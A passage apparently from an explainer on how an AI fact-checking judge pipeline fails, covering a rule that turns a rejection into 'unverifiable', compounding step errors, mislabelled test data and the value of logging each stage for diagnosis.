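| Checking the verdict | The judge rejects the claim, but a faulty rule changes the verdict to "unverifiable" |
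| Scoring | The formula ignores unverifiable claims, so the old toll costs the report nothing |

Even if each of a judge's eight steps worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, all eight would succeed only 66% of the time. This estimate is rough because some mistakes could cancel out or be harmless, but it shows why adding steps doesn't automatically make a judge more reliable.

The labels used to test the judge can be wrong too. If the expert who labelled the claim also relied on the 2021 page, the test would count a correct verdict from the judge as a mistake unless someone rechecked the label.

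The fix depends on which step failed. A better search engine would help if the minutes never appeared in the results, but not if the judge misread them. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they save the queries, the retrieved pages, the evidence in the final prompt, and the judge's verdict before any rule changes it.
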